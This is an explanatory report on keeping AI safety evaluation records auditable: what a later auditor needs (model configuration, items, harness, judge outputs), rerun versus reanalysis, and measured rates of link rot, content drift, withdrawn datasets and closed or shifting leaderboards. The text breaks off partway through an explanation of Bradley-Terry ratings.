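# Keeping AI safety evaluation evidence available for later audits and regulators

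## What a later auditor needs from an AI safety evaluation

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system has some safety property, such as refusing to help people make weapons. Developers, government institutes and outside auditors run these evaluations, often before a model's release, and publish the results as short safety claims, which are statements that a named AI system has some safety property. A hypothetical but typical claim is "model M refuses 98% of dangerous requests on benchmark B". Customers and authorities may rely on such a claim for years after the test, but they can check it only if somebody kept the evaluation record. This record is everything needed to check the reported result: the identity of the model, the test items, the settings, the code, the outputs, the scores and the report.

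### From the test to the published claim

Suppose that B is a file of 500 written requests, each for something harmful, and that M runs on its developer's own servers. The testers have no copy of M, so they query it through an endpoint, which is the address and model name used to reach a hosted model. A program called the harness sends the requests, collects the answers and scores them. Because no simple rule can tell a refusal from a polite half-answer, the harness passes each answer to a second language model, the judge, with instructions on what counts as refusing. The judge labels 490 of the 500 answers as refusals, a rate of 98%. The testers publish a report with links to the web pages that describe M and B.

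The claim now depends on the model and everything its provider has added around it, the test items, the harness and its settings, the judge, the raw outputs, the scores, the report, and the pages it cites. Any of these can be lost while the others remain available.

"Model M" is the vaguest term in the claim. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists what may affect the behaviour of a hosted system: the weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), system prompts (standing instructions that the provider adds to each conversation), tools, safety filters, sampling settings, serving software, hardware and the routing of requests. Together these make up the serving configuration. Many of the 490 refusals could have come from a filter in front of M rather than from M itself. For this reason, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues,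 2025), a proposal for what evaluation reports should disclose, asks auditors to state whether they tested a system with or without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* gives some results for the same model twice, and the figures differ between the model as developers reach it, with no added instructions, and the model on the company's own website, with a system prompt.

The model name also does not establish which configuration answered. Some names are aliases, which the provider points at different versions over time. OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, says that the alias gpt-5.6 routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol. Other names are snapshots, which are dated or fixed versions that the provider says will not change. The two can look the same. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6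 is itself a snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a single undated name under "snapshots and aliases". Even a snapshot does not fix everything that affects behaviour. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a model ID constant, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. A classifier update could matter for a claim about refusals, because the classifier may have been what refused the requests.

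The test items and the harness raise smaller but more numerous questions. B may exist in several revisions, and the testers may have used only part of it. A length limit may have cut off some answers before the harmful part, so that the judge scored only a harmless opening. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a handbook on running and testing language models, therefore asks testers to record the dataset revision, the identifier and order of each item, the exact prompt template, the length limit and the version of the scoring program. If a model judges the answers, Verma also asks for the judge's revision, prompt and settings. Testers should write this record before the run starts, since a record reconstructed afterwards can omit the condition that changed the score.

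The run itself then produces item-level data, the model's answer and score on each question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every benchmark run generates such data and that testers routinely discard it once they have the average score. If M's data were discarded, an auditor could not tell from the published figure which ten answers were not refusals. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a pass/fail label alone can hide whether a failure came from a limit of ability, an ambiguous policy, conflicting instructions or an unsteady judge, and the answers and the judge's decisions are needed to tell these causes apart.

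*Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) describes a log from a test with 40 research tasks. The log is a 112-megabyte compressed file with a header that lists the task, the model and the scorer. It has a separate record for each task, which contains the full task text, the report the system wrote, lists of the files it produced, and the scorer's verdict and explanation on each point of the marking scheme. The model name in a log does not prove which model answered. In this log, the header has the label of the model that the testers had configured, while the records of an offline replay have the name of a mock model. Both entries are correct because they describe different roles, but they could easily mislead a reader who found the log without the paper.

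Finally, a later auditor needs the report and the pages it cites, many of which are on other people's websites. Link rot means that a web address no longer returns any content. *SemLink* (2026), a paper on automatic link checking, describes the usual sign as a "not found" or "gone" error. Content drift is harder to notice, because the address still works but shows something other than what the author cited. *Predicting the longevity of resources shared in scientific publications* (2022) treats drift as a related phenomenon, in which a resource changes until it is no longer relevant to the original citation. Reference rot covers both. Drift can do more harm to a check on M than link rot can. If B's maintainers replace 60 of the 500 requests and keep the same address, a careful reader who follows the link will compare the 98% with a version of the test that was never run on M.

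### Who comes back to the claim

A later auditor may be a regulator investigating an incident. Suppose M has given a user working instructions for a poison. The regulator needs the test items and the item-level data to find out whether the test contained requests of this kind and how M answered them. The average doesn't show this, because M could score 98% by refusing every request about explosives and answering all ten about poisons. In the European Union, according to the European Commission's text of the AI Act, *Article 91* allows the Commission to request documents from the provider of a general-purpose model such as M, and *Article 92* allows its AI Office to evaluate the model itself, through the provider's interface or other means, including source code. But a new evaluation shows how M behaves now, perhaps after a repair. The Act addresses a version of this problem for "high-risk"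 systems, its term for AI in certain sensitive uses. Under *Article 73*, the provider must investigate a serious incident, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Suppose a company has built M into a product that needs a certificate under the same Act. The European Commission's text of *Article 44* limits certificates to four or five years, depending on the kind of system, and allows extensions after a re-assessment. (The rules for high-risk systems will start to apply only in December 2027, or in August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).) An auditor renewing the certificate must find out whether the product still runs on the system that the testers examined, and so needs records of the serving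 configuration at the time of the tests and at renewal. Staufer and colleagues propose that the original report state when its result goes out of date, for example after substantial further training, a change of components or a new context of use.

Suppose a customer who bought access to M because of the 98% figure sues the developer. The court needs to know what the report and its supporting pages contained on the day of the purchase, which a new test of M cannot show. It therefore needs dated copies and proof that they have not been altered. A hash can supply part of that proof. It is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If the developer deposited the report's hash with an outside party on the day of publication, anyone can recompute the hash from the copy in court and compare the two. A match shows that the file is the same, but not that its contents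 were true.

A researcher replicating the result wants to know whether another team would also get 98% by doing what the testers did. The researcher needs the items, the harness, its settings and the judge. They also need continued access to M, which no file can provide if M is a hosted model.

### Rerun and reanalysis

Later auditors can check an evaluation's reported score in two ways. In a rerun, they query the model again. In a reanalysis, they rescore or re-examine the outputs that the original testers saved, without querying the model.

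A rerun is the more natural test of a claim about M because it can in principle reproduce the behaviour, but it is also the more fragile. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of language models inside voice assistants, can replay its own simulated parts exactly. It can replay calls to a provider's model only as far as the endpoint applies the recorded settings, which varies in practice. According to Verma, a good run record is enough for an audit and for rerunning the test under the intended conditions. Reproducing the text character for character may also require the request history, the server's batching of requests, its cache contents, the random states and an image of the whole software environment. Outside testers of a hosted model see almost none of this extra information.

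A reanalysis needs only saved files, unless the scorer is itself a model that has to be run again. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional companionship, saved one batch of conversations per language and later added further judges, up to a panel of three, without running the tested models again. *Scoring Workflow*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) manual for its evaluation harness, Inspect, shows how to score an old log with a new scorer or another judge model. By default, the new scores are added to the log alongside the old ones. An overwrite option removes the old scores, and with them the evidence for any figure the testers published. When the scorer is a model, the command uses the endpoint recorded in the log unless the user names another, as UK AISI's *inspect score* explains. Reanalysing M's answers with the original judge therefore requires that judge to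 be available. If it isn't, a later auditor can still read the 500 answers and the old verdicts, or use a new judge, but cannot test whether the original judge would give the same verdicts again.

*Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (Kozłowski, 2026) shows what saved files can and cannot repair. The audited project had compared two prompts for describing chest X-rays across five families of models. Without running any model again, Kozłowski used the archived table of results to correct calculations that had paired some observations wrongly. But the preserved code also showed that, for one model, the project had used the same third prompt in both conditions instead of the two it meant to compare. Reanalysis could not fix this because the intended comparison had never been run on that model, and Kozłowski withdrew the claims about performance and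 prompts. The archive made the error visible, whereas a rerun with corrected code would probably have hidden it.

### Unverifiable and false

Suppose an auditor returns to M after two years and sends the 500 requests to the same endpoint. M refuses 455 of them, or 91%, compared with the published 98%. The gap of 35 requests is too wide to be explained by chance variation in the answers. Ristea and Mavroudis show that such a gap has several possible causes: the original claim may have been wrong, the auditor's method may differ from the testers', or the system behind the name may have changed. With a full record, the auditor could check these in turn by rescoring the old answers, comparing the settings and comparing the configurations, but the report alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

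On their analysis, the claim about M has two parts: that some configuration refused 98% of the requests, and that the name "M" still identifies that configuration. If the first part fails, the claim is false. If only the second fails, the claim may still be true of the system the testers examined, but a later party cannot identify that system. A bound claim is one whose tested system a later party can still identify. The distinction matters for fairness as well as logic. If a reanalysis found that the judge had mistaken 20 harmful answers for refusals, the correct figure would be 470 out of 500, or 94%, and the auditor could reasonably call the published figure an error. If the answers are gone, nobody can recount them, so the developer can no longer defend the 98% and a critic can no longer refute it.

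Kozłowski applies the same rule to single entries in a record. A missing exact model identifier limits what an auditor can attribute to that model, but does not show that the wrong model ran. If two conditions that should have had different prompts had identical ones, however, the record does show the fault.

The objection that this is too generous to developers, who could escape correction by keeping nothing, has some merit. If a developer kept the logs of every favourable test and lost the rest, a reader would be right to be suspicious because of that pattern, though not because of any one gap. In the meantime, nobody has to accept the 98% figure. It may be true, but it is a poor basis for renewing a certificate if nobody can check it.

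### Four kinds of loss

The evidence on how records disappear covers four kinds of loss, and each would damage the claim about M differently. Websites disappear, and the report's references to them stop working. Leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by their scores, close or change their tests and scoring rules, so M's 98% is either no longer listed or listed beside figures from a different test. Owners delete or withdraw datasets, and without the 500 requests nobody can tell what "dangerous" meant. Providers change models without changing their names, or retire them and stop answering requests to them. The notice can be short compared with the life of a certificate. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI told developers on June 2, 2026 that it would remove several image models from its interface on December 1. After that date, an auditor cannot rerun a test of those models through OpenAI,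 and can reanalyse it only if somebody saved the pictures.

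## How often cited web material disappears: counts from courts, journals, the web and AI research

Researchers have found that anywhere from a few per cent to more than 70% of cited or published web material can no longer be reached. Much of that spread comes from differences in the kind of material sampled, its age, and what the researchers counted as gone, so no single figure can be used as the chance that an auditor will find the evidence for the claim about M.

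### Courts and law journals

Legal citations are a good test case because a footnote in a court opinion usually makes clear what the linked page should contain. Two counts of the links in US Supreme Court opinions still reached very different results. *Something Rotten in the State of Legal Citation* (Liebler and Liebert, 2013) found that 29% of the links in opinions from 1996 to 2010 no longer worked. A count published a year later found that nearly half led to material that had changed or disappeared, according to *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks*, a Columbia Journalism Review article by some of the researchers involved.

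Most of the difference comes from how the two teams defined a dead link. Liebler and Liebert counted a link as dead if it returned an error page. The later team also opened every page that loaded and compared it with the footnote. Of the 555 links they checked in June 2013, 202 (36%) returned an error or no answer, and another 76 (14%) led to a page without the cited material. The 36% is only seven points above Liebler and Liebert's figure, a gap that the later date of the check and two more terms of opinions could explain.

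An automatic check would have missed the other 76 failures because each address still returned a page. In 32 cases the address redirected elsewhere, often to a home page after the owner had reorganised the site. In 29 cases the server returned an error message but labelled it a success. Only five were pages whose owners had updated the text. One address cited in a 2011 opinion showed a message about that opinion and about how fleeting information is.

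The same team reported that more than 70% of the links in three Harvard law journals, in articles from 1996 to 2012, no longer produced the cited material. That figure is probably too high, because the team sampled each kind of server response separately, which overrepresented dead links. Depending on the journal, 60% to 67% of all links returned a page, and 64% to 68% of the returned pages that the team opened still had the cited material. Multiplying the two rates for each journal leaves 38% to 45% of links intact, a loss of roughly 55% to 62%, even though the journals' editors check citations with unusual care.

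### Science journals

*Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2014) examined over a million web references from more than 3.5 million articles in science, technology and medicine, published between 1997 and 2012. The references were to software, datasets, project sites, blogs and similar material. The study excluded references to other journal articles, which have permanent identifiers and archives of their own. It checked whether each address still responded and, as a stricter test, searched several web archives for a copy made close enough to the citation date to represent what the citing author had seen.

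By this test, one in five articles had reference rot. The share is that low only because most articles cited no such web material. Among those that did, seven in ten had reference rot.

This count is more relevant to an audit than many larger ones because of its requirement about dates. If a web archive saved B's page two years after the testers used it, an auditor cannot tell from the copy which 500 requests they sent to M. Earlier researchers had usually accepted archived copies of any date.

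In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) studied content drift in the same collection of references by comparing the text of cited pages over time. Three out of four references led to changed content. A page can still support a citation after its owner, for example, adds a news item or corrects a date, so the share of citations that failed may be lower than three-quarters. But a reader who has only the current page cannot tell a harmless change from a harmful one.

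### News sites and the wider web

Authors choose the pages they cite, so those pages may not be typical of the web. Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024), in the Pew Research Center report *When Online Content Disappears*, measured loss among web pages in general. They took about 91,000 pages for each year from 2013 to 2023 from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that regularly copies large parts of the web, and tried to open them in October and November 2023. They found that 38% of the pages from 2013 were gone, as were 22% of those from 2021 and 8% of those that Common Crawl had collected only months earlier.

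If the older pages disappeared at the same pace as the newer ones, more than half of the ten-year loss happened within about two and a half years. An auditor who returns to a claim after two years may therefore find that the evidence is already gone. The share of pages lost didn't rise steadily with age, though. It was 26% for pages from 2017 and 32% for pages from 2019.

Chapekis and colleagues relied on status codes, the numbers a server sends with every response, such as 200 for success and 404 for a page it could not find. They counted a page as gone if its domain no longer existed or if the server returned one of nine codes for missing content or a failed server. They counted all doubtful cases as accessible, including most timeouts and "soft 404s", which are error pages sent with a success code. Opening each page by hand would therefore probably have revealed a loss above 38%. The study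 did not cover changes to page content.

Automatic checks can also count too many pages as dead, because some sites block programs but let people in, and a server may be down only for an afternoon. Chapekis and colleagues reduced the errors from blocking by retrying failed pages with settings that made their program look like an ordinary browser. They also did not count a "forbidden" response, which blocked programs often receive, as a loss. A study that counts every error as a dead page will report more losses from the same addresses.

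The *New York Times* study that Bowers, Stanton and Zittrain describe in CJR checked links both by program and by hand. The newspaper gave the team the links from its online articles between 1996 and mid-2019. Of some 2.3 million links to other sites, 72% pointed to a specific page rather than a home page, and the team tested these with a program. A quarter were dead, including 6% of those from 2018, 43% from 2008 and 72% from 1998. Reviewers then opened 4,500 links that the program had passed and found that 13% no longer led to the information the article had relied on. This drift increased with age, from 4% of working links in articles from 2019 to 25% in those from 2009.

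If 25% of links are dead and 13% of the remaining 75% have drifted, about 35% have failed in total. A program that only looked for errors would have missed the drifted links, which are more than a quarter of those failures. For links from 2008 and 2009, the same calculation gives a total failure rate of roughly 57%.

One of the team's examples of drift resembles a problem AI auditors could face. A 2008 newspaper article about a congressional race linked to the page of a New York City council member. The address belongs to the council district, so it later showed the page of whoever held the seat. The link still worked, and the council had no reason to think it had damaged the newspaper's evidence. A developer's page for "our latest model" works the same way. A safety report may cite that page to describe M, but the page will eventually describe M's successor.

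Government addresses offer no special protection. Liebler and Liebert found that government and non-government sources disappeared from Supreme Court citations at similar rates, and the *New York Times* team saw higher rates of loss for specific pages on government and university sites than for others. They explain that the White House keeps its web address while each new administration replaces much of what is behind it. (The authors have worked on Perma.cc, a service that saves copies of cited pages, and mention it as a remedy.)

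Loss rates also depend on whether researchers count links or the documents that contain them. Chapekis and colleagues found that 11% of the reference links in a sample of English Wikipedia articles were dead, but 54% of the articles had at least one dead reference. On government sites, the figures were 6% of links and 21% of pages. In the *New York Times*, 53% of the articles with links to specific pages had at least one dead link. Safety reports also contain many links, so an auditor can be likely to find something missing even when the loss rate per link is low.

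### Archived copies and samples drawn from archives

A dead address does not always mean that the material is lost, since somebody may have saved a copy. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, runs the largest public collection of such copies, the Wayback Machine. In April 2026 it published a reanalysis of Pew's data, Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten*, which covers the 5.4 million addresses that Chapekis and colleagues had taken from general web pages, news sites, government sites and Wikipedia references. It found the following:

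| Is the address alive? | Does the Wayback Machine have a copy? | Share of all addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 56% |
| Yes | No | 18% |
| No | Yes | 16% |
| No | No | 10% |

All four percentages are shares of the whole collection. The 26% of addresses that were dead include the 16% that were dead but archived, so a reader could find some version of about three in five dead pages. Prompt action would help most with the 18% that were alive but unarchived, since nobody can save a page after it has gone.

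The results for pages from 2013 are less encouraging. About 38% of the dead ones had a copy, or 15% of all pages from that year, which leaves nearly a quarter neither online nor in the Wayback Machine. The Archive warns that the apparent near-complete coverage of the most recent pages is misleading. In recent years the Wayback Machine has taken in data from Common Crawl, which was also the source of Pew's sample, so recent pages in the sample were already set to be archived.

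The Archive's figures are approximate because it judged pages by their status codes, without looking for soft 404s, and left out smaller web archives, which may have some of the missing 10%. For an audit, the more serious limitation is that it counted an address as archived regardless of when the copy was made. By Klein and colleagues' standard, some of the 16% would still count as lost, because the copy was saved too early or too late to show what the author cited.

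A sample taken from an archive can distort the results much more than this. In *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine*, Garg, Alam and colleagues (2025) collected 27.3 million addresses that the Wayback Machine had archived between 1996 and 2021. Only 35% were still active in 2023, according to *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), a poster on the same project. For 30% of the 7 million domains in the sample, the system that translates domain names into network addresses returned an error. Many of the owners had presumably given up the name, which would make every page on the site unreachable at its original address.

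The sample goes back 17 years further than Pew's, so the 35% may not be as much worse than Pew's result as it seems. The sample also can't show how often the Wayback Machine saves pages before they die, because it includes only addresses with an archived copy. The Internet Archive, which collaborated on the project, notes this limitation. It gives a similar warning about its partial reconstruction of the *New York Times* study, in which only 2% of links from 2013 were both dead and unarchived. It took those links from newspaper pages in the Wayback Machine, and links on archived pages are more likely than others to have been archived too.

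Common Crawl has a milder form of the same bias. Its programs find pages by following links on the open web, so the Pew sample has few pages that nobody linked to and none from behind a login. Much of the evidence for AI evaluations is on pages of these two kinds.

### AI benchmarks, datasets and code

AI researchers publish datasets and test code mostly on specialised platforms and competition websites. Counts of this material tend to show fewer dead links than counts of older web pages, but more ways that a working link can fail to give readers what they need.

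In *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 241 biomedical image analysis competitions from 2018 to 2023. The competitions had 458 tasks, each with its own assessment or leaderboard. The competition's website no longer worked for 3% of the tasks (about 14). For 8%, the organisers had declared a licence for the data but the data was no longer available, for instance because the competition had ended or a platform had closed. The 8% appears to be a share of the 398 tasks whose licence terms the reviewers could interpret, or about 32 tasks. A link checker can't detect this kind of loss if the site still works and describes the dataset and its licence.

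Reinke and colleagues also found that 20% of the datasets required the organisers' approval. They note that such datasets can become unreachable once the key organisers leave their institutions. Even if the address and files still exist, there may be nobody left who can grant access.

Results for recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, are somewhat worse. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) lists 186 datasets with a link. Of these links, 23 (12.4%) were broken and four (2.2%) led to competitions that had closed, a combined loss of about 15%. A count of links leaves out another 30 datasets that their owners no longer shared. Including those 30 in both the losses and the total raises the loss rate to about 26%.

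The broadest survey of safety benchmarks, *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), catalogues 195 released between 2018 and 2026. It classes 137 of their code repositories on GitHub and 96 of their datasets on the Hugging Face platform as "stale", equal to 70% and 49% of the benchmarks. These percentages can't be taken as rates of loss, because Solanke does not define "stale", and the word ordinarily describes a project that nobody has updated for some time. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) applied a fixed rule for activity to 28 tools that test how well models withstand disturbed or hostile inputs. It found only five active, though the other 23 may all still be available for download.

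An auditor may prefer a stale repository, because monthly improvements make the tested version harder to find. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines artifacts, the code and data that accompany a paper, from four software engineering conferences. At each conference, on average, more than half of the artifacts on GitHub were changed by their authors after the conference. A GitHub address shows the newest version unless the citation specifies an older one. On Zenodo, a repository for research files, the address of an old version still shows that version, with a notice that a newer one exists.

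Neglected tests can also stop working because the software they depend on keeps changing. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 31 safety benchmarks for language models, published between November 2022 and November 2024. The benchmarks cover attempts to talk a model out of its rules, instructions hidden in its input, and false statements by the model. Two researchers independently followed each repository's instructions, with a four-hour limit for setup and repairs, and the team recorded the better result. Of the 31 benchmarks, 27 (87%) had accessible repositories, but only 12 (39%) ran without modification.

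One cause was that some benchmarks used OpenAI's software library without specifying a version. Version 1.0 of the library included changes that broke compatibility with older code, so those benchmarks could stop working after its release. Users then had to write their own repairs, and Chu and colleagues warn that different repairs may produce different scores. If an auditor gets 91% for M with a repaired copy of B, the repair is another possible explanation for the gap from the published 98%.

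The 87% can't be treated as a survival rate, because the other four benchmarks may never have had a public repository and all 31 were recent. Older code is a better guide to what happens over time. *Automatic Analysis of Available Source Code of Top Artificial Intelligence Conference Papers* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined 36,679 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2010 and 2019. It found that 20.5% of the papers linked to their own code and that 8.1% of those links had failed, including addresses that open but have no code behind them. Even with this broad definition of failure, papers that gave no code link outnumbered those with failed links by nearly fifty to one. The study trained its program for recognising such links on records from Papers with Code, an index that has since closed.

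Liu and colleagues give the best breakdown by age and host. They opened the links to 1,487 artifacts by hand and found 9.4% of them dead overall. The results by year of publication were:

| Year of publication | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead links | 29.8% | 22.6% | 5.2% | 4.3% | 1.8% | 4.8% |

Age alone does not easily explain the sudden drop between 2018 and 2019. Over the same six years, the share of artifacts hosted on personal and institutional websites and temporary file-sharing drives fell from 55.6% to 19.7%. The failure rate was 32.6% for links to temporary drives and 11.8% for links to personal homepages, compared with 6.4% for GitHub and 7.1% for Zenodo and similar platforms. Older artifacts were thus more likely to be on hosts where files disappear, and the figures do not separate the effect of the host from that of age.

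There is also some evidence that artifacts disappear as they age. Liu and colleagues cite a study that checked artifacts in 2019 and found 5.4% of those from 2018 dead. Their own later check found 22.6% dead for the same publication year. The two samples come from overlapping but different sets of conferences and journals, so the comparison is rough. *Requirements Quality Research Artifacts* (2024) supports the earlier conclusion about hosting with a smaller sample. Among 94 artifacts from research on software requirements, those on public hosting services were much more likely to remain available.

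Although Zenodo and similar platforms exist to preserve files, they did no better than GitHub. The difference was less than one percentage point, which is too small to mean much, and Zenodo hosted none of the artifacts in 2017. The comparison does support a warning against private drives and homepages, where an expired sharing link or a change of job can remove the evidence for a published result.

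### The chance that a whole record survives

All these rates are for single items, but a later auditor of the claim about M needs several together. Suppose the auditor needs six: a description of the tested system, the 500 requests, the harness with its settings, M's answers, the judge's verdicts and the report. Suppose also that each is a separate public web page with a 62% chance of surviving ten years, which is the share of the 2013 pages in Pew's sample that were still accessible in 2023.

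If the losses are independent, meaning that the loss of one item does not make the loss of another more or less likely, the chance that all six survive is 0.62^6, or about 6%. If the six items always survive or vanish together, the chance is the same as for a single item, 62%. The same calculation for two other rates shows how much depends on the starting figure:

| Chance that one item survives | Where the rate comes from | All six survive, independent losses | All six survive, losses always together |
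|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | Pew's pages from 2013, still online | 6% | 62% |
| 77% | The same pages, online or in the Wayback Machine | 21% | 77% |
| 92% | Code from AI conferences, 2010–2019 | 60% | 92% |

Lin and colleagues combined code of different ages, so the last row does not describe a ten-year period. It still shows that even an 8% loss rate per item leaves a 40% chance that an auditor will find the record incomplete.

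Real losses are partly independent and partly shared. In Pew's sample of all years, 25% of pages had disappeared, 16% from sites that still worked and 9% along with their whole domain. If the six items are on one site and these rates apply, the site has a 91% chance of surviving, and each page on a surviving site has a 75/91 chance, or about 82%. The chance of finding all six is then 0.91 × (75/91)^6, or about 29%, compared with 18% if the pages were on six unrelated sites. This calculation still treats the losses of single pages as independent, although an owner who reorganises a site often breaks many addresses on the same day.

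Keeping everything in one place therefore makes both a complete record and a total loss more likely. At the ten-year rate, the probability that all six items disappear is 0.3% (0.38^6) if losses are independent and 38% if the items are always lost together. The higher risk of losing everything matters because an incomplete record can still be useful. The requests and M's answers alone are enough for a reanalysis.

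Keeping a second copy of each item in an independent place helps far more than choosing between one site and six. Each item is then lost only if both copies are, with a probability of 0.38 × 0.38, or 14%, and the chance that all six items survive rises from 6% to 39%. The gain depends on the copies being independent, so two folders on the same company's server do not count as two places, and neither do two repositories under one employee's account.

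The 62% is only an illustration, and it may be too low for published evaluation files. Pew's sample included every kind of page that Common Crawl found, from shops to abandoned blogs, while benchmark code is usually on platforms where Liu and colleagues found that 6% or 7% of links had failed. Institutions that run safety evaluations may also have more reason to preserve their files than the owner of an average web page. However, the counts of AI material mostly cover short periods, and nobody can yet observe whether a safety benchmark from 2023 remains available after ten years. The counts also don't show whether the available files work or are the right version.

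None of these counts include records that were never public. The raw answers from a test of dangerous capabilities are often too sensitive to publish, so they remain on the testers' own machines, and deleting them leaves no dead link for a researcher to count. Link-rot studies therefore cannot show how long such files last. They may be more likely to survive than a web page if the organisation has a firm rule for keeping them, or much less likely if they depend on one employee's storage account.

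Hosted models can become unavailable much faster than a typical web page disappears. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) re-examined an evaluation whose measurements ran from May 30 to June 11, 2026. By August 17, ten of the fifteen models it originally named were no longer available, so nobody can repeat the evaluation as specified, but its raw outputs survive and can still be reanalyzed.

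## Leaderboards that closed or changed and datasets that were withdrawn

A count of dead links shows only how much material has gone, while case reports can show who removed it, what they left behind and which claims depended on it. Case reports cannot show how common such losses are, because nobody keeps a complete list of AI leaderboards and datasets from which to calculate a rate, and researchers mostly describe prominent cases. For example, *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) started from a list of 54 datasets for recognising faces and people, and chose the two most cited of those that their creators had withdrawn. An obscure benchmark that disappeared without complaint would probably go unreported.

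### Leaderboards that closed

Papers with Code was a public website, edited like a wiki, that linked AI papers to their code and ranked the best results on each test. Meta bought it in 2019 and promised to keep it neutral, open and free. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), Meta shut the site down on July 24 and 25, 2025, without notice. Within days, its address led to a Hugging Face page of trending papers. Old links to the site's tables therefore still open a page, but not the one cited, which makes them cases of content drift rather than link rot.

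Accounts of how many leaderboards the site had differ widely. Codesota, which presents itself as the successor and so has a reason to describe a large loss, gives 9,327. Coursera's *Papers With Code* gives 1,500, but that count is for the time of the merger with Meta, more than five years before the closure. The surviving copy of the evaluation tables, in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, has about 2,250 rows, which appear to be tasks rather than leaderboards. In the data format that Papers with Code's *sota-extractor* documents, a file is a list of tasks, and one task can contain subtasks and the result tables for several datasets. The file could hold 9,327 leaderboards if each row had about four tables on average.

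That makes Codesota's figure plausible but doesn't confirm it. Codesota also gives 79,817 links between papers and code, while the archive's file of such links has about 300,000 rows, so Codesota's figures may be from an earlier date. Getting an exact number would require counting every table nested inside the tasks. The 1,500 and the 2,250 are not competing estimates of what the site had when it closed.

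Papers with Code had published its data in five files: papers with their abstracts, links from papers to code, evaluation tables, methods, and datasets. The release's description on GitHub only linked to these files on the site's own server, so anyone who had saved just the description would have lost the data. Volunteers saved the data, and the scores can still be read in their copies or in the original papers, but the pages that linked each test to its papers, code and ranking are gone.

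Claims about a particular date lost the most support. Suppose a company wrote in March 2023 that its model was first on a certain Papers with Code table. The final data shows who was first at the end. Unless somebody saved the table in March 2023, a reader cannot tell whether an editor later added an older result, corrected a score or deleted a rival model's entry.

In 2026 Niels Rogge, who works on open-source software at Hugging Face, began to revive Papers with Code under the old name at a new address. He has started with well-known papers, using AI agents to extract the results and checking them himself. This gives researchers current tables again, but it does not repair old references, and "first on Papers with Code" can now refer to two sites with different tables.

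The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, announced on its *Leaderboards* site that it would archive its leaderboards in mid-May 2025, refuse new submissions and keep past results visible. Under such a plan, an old reference still leads to the score it cites. But if a leaderboard's operator keeps the correct answers secret and does all the scoring, nobody else can test a model in the same way after submissions close.

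In March 2025, Hugging Face retired its Open LLM Leaderboard, which had run downloadable models through a common set of tests. Researchers were still using its stored results more than a year later. *BayesAME* (2026), a paper on testing models with fewer questions, used the leaderboard's scores for five benchmarks and the probabilities that models had assigned to the possible answers. These probabilities made it possible to calculate finer scores than right or wrong, which the published averages would not have allowed. The researchers had to discard some records because of incomplete entries, formatting problems or tests that had timed out, which left between 102 and 288 models, depending on the benchmark.

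### How a rank can change when the model does not

A leaderboard can also stay online but no longer support a claim based on it. Suppose a public leaderboard ranks model M third for refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cites that rank in its safety report. A year later, the same leaderboard ranks M sixth, although neither M nor its serving configuration has changed.

The simplest explanation is that three better models were added to the table. M's score is the same as before, and a reader who has both versions can see what happened. Removing models has the opposite effect. If the operator drops the two models above M, M rises to first place even though it refuses no more requests than before.

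Replacing test questions can change a leaderboard's order even when the models stay the same. Suppose model M answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model N answers 78. The maintainers then replace 20 questions, of which M had answered 18 correctly and N 12. On the 20 new questions, M gets 12 right and N gets 15, so M's total falls to 74 and N's rises to 81. If the leaderboard doesn't show which version of the test was used, a reader may conclude that M became worse.

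A change in scoring rules can also change which system ranks first, even if the systems' answers stay the same. Suppose one system always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks, and another has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt. With one attempt per task, the first system scores 60 and the second is expected to score 50. If the operator switches to counting the better of two attempts, the first still scores 60, but the second is expected to score 75. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) found, in public results for AI agents, that the rules for repeated attempts, the source of the correct labels and the weighing of costs against success can all change a score or which system ranks first.

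Operators may also revise scores because the old ones were wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes four unnoticed errors, large enough to reorder public leaderboards, in the programs that run and score agent tests rather than in the benchmark designs. Correcting such errors makes a leaderboard more accurate but removes the support for claims based on the old ranks. Readers can't tell why those claims lost their support unless the old scores and a notice of the correction remain available.

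Ratings based on pairwise comparisons can move in a less obvious way, because the rating of each model depends on the results of others. Many such leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives every competitor a positive strength, written π. The probability that model A beats model B is then

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

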